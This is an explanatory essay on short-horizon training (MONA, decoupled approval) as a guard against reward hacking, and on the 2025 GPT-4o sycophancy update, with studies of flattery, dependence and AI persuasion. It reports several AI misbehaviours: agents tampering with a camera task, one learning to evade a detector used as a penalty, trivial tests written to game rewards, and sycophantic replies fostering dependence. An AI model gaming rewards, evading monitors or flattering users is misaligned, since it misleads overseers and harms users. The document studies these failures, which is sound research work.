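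Decoupling also reduced this immediate tampering, but the proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all submitted actions by the same amount. A reply that puts a user in a generous mood might roughly satisfy this assumption, because the user would rate any other reply more highly too. Flattery doesn't satisfy it, because the user must read a flattering reply to rate it, and the flattery raises that reply's rating more than it would raise an honest reply's. Decoupled approval therefore offers little protection against sycophancy, even though it removes an incentive that γ = 0 leaves in place.

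### What short horizons cost

Christiano had expected an approval-directed agent to pass up winning moves that its overseer mistook for blunders. Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of such a move, AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players at first.

Filan thought this was a poor example, because the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously. In his view, some opening moves that computers discovered are better examples, since people understand them only after looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur and measuring how much better it became than the amateur.

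In theory, it could become better. If approval equals the true expected value of continuing with the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If approval measures how well a particular expert would do from the next step onward, MONA learns a policy at least as good as the expert's. It chooses the best available step assuming the expert will take over afterward, and doing so at every step can't do worse than copying the expert. Lindner also pointed out that he can recognize a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

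An overseer's forecasts will be less accurate than either theorem assumes. Heath replaced perfect approval in the camera task with approval from simple trained models. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once.

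The trained approval also started with an advantage because it drew on examples of the trick, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognize the trick. Heath used one model to predict whether an action belonged to intended behavior and another, trained on those examples, to predict whether it belonged to hacking, then subtracted the second prediction from the first.

For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues consider it better to monitor agents and correct reward hacking when it appears than to use MONA. But they warn against making a weak monitor part of the reward, since an agent may learn to evade it. Uesato and colleagues had already seen this happen. They trained a detector that caught all of an existing agent's tampering, then penalized a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered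 undetected in 46% of episodes.

### How long a step can be

MONA's protection also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose the programming agent wrote its tests and its program in a single output and received one reward for both. Writing trivial tests would then raise that output's score. With the invented scores from earlier, trivial tests would score higher, 1.09 to 0.8, even with γ at 0. The theorem would still be true, but it doesn't cover manipulation within a single step.

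Rating a conversation only once, at the end, raises the same problem. Avoiding it requires scoring each reply separately, without letting later replies influence the scores of earlier ones.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. One turn of dialogue or one request to a website is often a natural unit. They think very capable systems might need very short steps, and nobody knows exactly how short. Very short steps make the overseer's job harder, because the overseer must give more ratings and predict the value of smaller actions whose purpose may not be obvious.

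Lindner argued that shorter steps still help, because an agent has fewer ways to fool an overseer in one step than in ten. Over a long sequence, the agent can also gradually reach situations that people don't understand, where they may rely on the measured reward instead of their own judgment. This is a plausible reason to prefer single-step problems, but Farquhar and colleagues note that long or consequential steps can be very hard to evaluate.

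How much MONA would change in practice depends on how long training episodes are now. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers were increasingly training language models over several steps and with longer horizons. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the episodes had become by 2026 because, as Lambert noted, there is a lack of published detail. The length of the tasks an agent can complete doesn't settle the question either, since a model may complete longer tasks than those it trained on. In the MONA experiments, the episodes with language models had only two steps, and the camera task, which allowed up to 50 moves, didn't use a language model.

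## User ratings, retention and influence across conversations, 2025 to 2026

Companies can reward a chatbot for single responses or conversations, but many of the people who rate it come back for months. The chatbot's influence over them can build up in that time even if no reward spans two conversations. This influence may be a by-product of replies that please people now, or the company may favor it by choosing the versions of the chatbot that people return to most. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT may have involved both.

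### How an update to GPT-4o became sycophantic

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential."

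OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score each response during training for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it, among other things.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

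A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 0.67 to 0.62. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the time horizon is still one response.

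OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed is uncertain. Still, the episode is evidence from real users for an incentive that Williams and colleagues had studied with simulated users.

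### Tests that missed the problem

Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it used its measures of deception more to track progress than to block a launch. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk.

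The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with other users'. The users who got it seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers who talked with the model thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

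The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If users like a flattering reply when they read it, they give it a thumbs-up, which rewards it in training, and they also prefer it in the test.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

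### Whether return visits favored the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. The version that performed best was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but the company released it anyway.

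OpenAI's posts support much of this. They confirm that good A/B results outweighed testers' doubts, and they list "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure. They don't mention return visits, but a spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The claim that HH brought people back more often comes from the four employees, and the article doesn't report how large the difference was or how long the test ran.

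Even if they are right, retention may not have changed the decision. Users also preferred HH, so OpenAI might have picked it anyway.

### How choosing between versions lengthens the horizon

Suppose a company trains five versions of a chatbot and rewards each response only for its own rating. One version tends to suggest that users needn't discuss their problems with anyone else. Its ratings are no better than the others', but its users come back more often. Training never rewards a reply for a user's return the next day. But when the company compares return rates and keeps this version, its choice depends on what happened after the conversation ended.

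Selecting models by A/B test is an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with a horizon roughly as long as the test. A week-long test can favor any model habit that brings users back within the week, even if the discount factor γ was 0 in training.

The strength of this selection depends on how many versions the company compares and how closely return visits are correlated with dependence. Suppose, for illustration, that both traits follow a bell curve across the five versions, with a correlation of 0.5. The version with the highest return rate will then be, on average, about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in its tendency to create dependence. If the company builds each new set of five from the previous winner, and each set varies as much as the first, five rounds will raise that tendency by about 2.9 standard deviations on average.

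Choosing one version out of five shapes a model less precisely than training, which updates it many times. The choice can only favor habits that some version already has, and further training on ratings might remove those habits between rounds. A high return rate may also mean only that the chatbot is useful. If dependence were unrelated to return visits, choosing versions by their return rate wouldn't increase it.

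Finding out whether a company selected for dependence would require a case where users rated one version higher but more of them returned to another. If the company kept the lower-rated version because more users returned to it, and some of them returned because they had come to rely on it too much, then its choice favored dependence. HH isn't such a case, because it did well on both ratings and retention. Any dependence it created may have been a by-product of flattery that users already liked.

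OpenAI still had reasons to care about retention after the rollback. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it felt colder. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo shows commercial pressure to measure success over weeks and months, but it doesn't show that OpenAI selected for dependence, since a company can also pursue that goal by making its product more useful.

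### A longer horizon as the remedy

OpenAI planned to fix the problem by heavily weighting "long-term user satisfaction." This is nearly the opposite of the short-horizon proposals, which treat credit for later ratings as the source of the danger.

A good argument for OpenAI's plan is that a user who follows flattering advice and opens a café that fails may regret it, and a rating six months later would reflect that. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment worked this way. But a user who has stopped consulting friends may still be highly satisfied with the chatbot six months later. In the invented example with three advisers, the adviser that fostered dependence had the highest total satisfaction over three sessions.

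The incentives therefore depend largely on what the company measures. Asking users whether past advice turned out well could penalize bad advice, but counting how many still use the product could reward dependence. OpenAI didn't define the term in its post.

### What one sycophantic conversation does to a user

A company can create lasting influence without intending to if flattery itself makes people want to return. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

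In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

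| Effect of the sycophantic version, in scale points | Imagined dispute, varied style | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
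| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7. Willingness to repair the conflict combined three items, one of which was whether the person should apologize. In the live chat, participants who received sycophantic replies scored about 25% higher on conviction than the other group, 10% lower on willingness to repair the conflict and 13% higher on intention to return. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

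Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply changed the effects on conviction or repair. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. They had little reason to rate it lower for flattery if they took its praise as impartial.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of ordinary flattery. The other chatbot had instructions to treat the user as being in the wrong, so some of the difference could come from people's reaction to its disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

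The study recorded people's stated intentions immediately after one interaction and did not check whether they came back, so it does not establish the "dependence" in its title. It does connect the two routes to influence, because the same replies earned higher ratings and made people more willing to return. Training on immediate ratings could therefore increase return visits even if nobody rewarded or measured them.

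Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an OpenAI and MIT study that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already lonely or unwell may also have used the chatbot more.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In one case, which led to a lawsuit, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline to a suicidal teenager but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. This resembles the first session of the hypothetical dependence-builder, but it is unclear from the case whether any rating or return visit had encouraged the behavior.

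### Whether 49 means percent or percentage points

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to the abstract, the models did so "49% more often than humans." News reports have interpreted this figure both as a relative increase and as a difference in percentage points.

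On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate would be 58% if the 49% increase is relative, or 88% if it is an increase of 49 percentage points.

The abstract's figure of 49 is almost certainly in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% human baseline, and the average difference is 48. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the range in its caption for the chart as 38 points above the baseline for Mistral-7B to 55 for Llama-17B. A similar chart for Reddit disputes uses a human baseline of 0%, so its differences can't be relative increases. The models therefore endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time on advice questions, more than twice as often as people did. The paper doesn't explain why the abstract has 49 and the chart 48. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had put the difference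 at 47 in their preprint.

The 87% is a share of only those answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the answers in other ways.

The models sided with the poster on 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so any disagreement with Reddit counted as sycophancy. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%.

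### How much one conversation can change

Chatbots can also influence people by arguing for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table gives the human persuaders' effects relative to that group.

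| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

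The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, and each conversation contained about 37 checkable factual claims, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

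Participants rarely noticed the inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Short-horizon approval, such as a rating given right after a conversation, may therefore reward a persuasive falsehood as readily as a persuasive fact.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

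Much of this influence faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments responded five to ten months after their conversations. For the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

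A single conversation can therefore shift an overseer's views considerably when she gives her rating, but leaves only a small effect months later. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. They also instructed the models to persuade, so their results show that chatbots can persuade people, but not whether training on ratings would lead them to do so. Persuading someone about housing policy is also different from making her trust or depend on the persuader.

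### What memory adds

Many chatbots keep notes on a user between conversations. These notes give the chatbot more information it can use to earn each rating, though they don't lengthen the reward horizon.

In the invented example where 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, encouraging a harmful habit benefited the chatbot only when it had seen a sign about 61 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A single remark is unlikely to be that revealing. But two independent clues, each eight times as common among vulnerable users, would together be 64 times as common, and a chatbot with memory could collect them in different months.

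Memory also undermines textbook RLHF's assumption that prompts come from a fixed collection and that answers don't affect later prompts. If a chatbot flatters a user today and the system records that he responds well to encouragement, tomorrow's prompt contains that note. The user may have changed too. As with the invented advisers, training on his later ratings can then reinforce replies that exploit a situation earlier replies helped create.

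OpenAI saw cases where memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally increases sycophancy. The April update changed both memory and user feedback, so it doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

### Rewards for whole conversations

If a model is rewarded for a whole conversation, training can reinforce an early reply because it made the user more trusting by the last reply. This lengthens the model's time horizon, but only to the end of the conversation.

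To go further, a company would have to connect rewards across a user's conversations, for example by rewarding every reply more if the user was still active a month later. Training would then directly encourage habit-forming replies. This would be much more powerful than choosing among five finished versions, because it could act on millions of replies and strengthen a tendency too slight to show up in an A/B test. In its account of the April update, OpenAI described signals that score responses and mentioned usage patterns only as something it measured in tests.

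### Giving up a rating now for influence later

The clearest evidence that a chatbot invests in later influence would be a model that gives responses users rate lower now because those responses raise its ratings later. The April update isn't such evidence, because users liked HH's flattery immediately. Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't provide it either, because sycophancy raised both the immediate rating and the intention to return. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't train their models on participants' reactions.

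Some earlier experiments show part of the pattern. Krueger and colleagues' simplest learners sometimes gave up reward on one step and gained on the next, but their game had no overseer. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, the trivial tests probably scored slightly lower than thorough ones, but the model gained by making its later task easier, not by changing an overseer's beliefs. Williams and colleagues' action-advice chatbot changed what simulated users did next, which raised its next rating, but the results don't establish that it accepted a lower first rating in exchange.

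An experiment could test this more directly by training two copies of a chatbot with the same memory and the same returning users. Training would reward one copy only for each reply's own rating, and the other also for the user's ratings in later conversations. The second copy might learn to discourage users from seeking other advice, even if this lowered its first ratings, and then earn higher ratings from users who had come to rely on it. If only the second copy learned to do this, the longer horizon would be the likely cause. If both copies' users became equally dependent, the dependence would more likely be a by-product of replies that people already rated highly.
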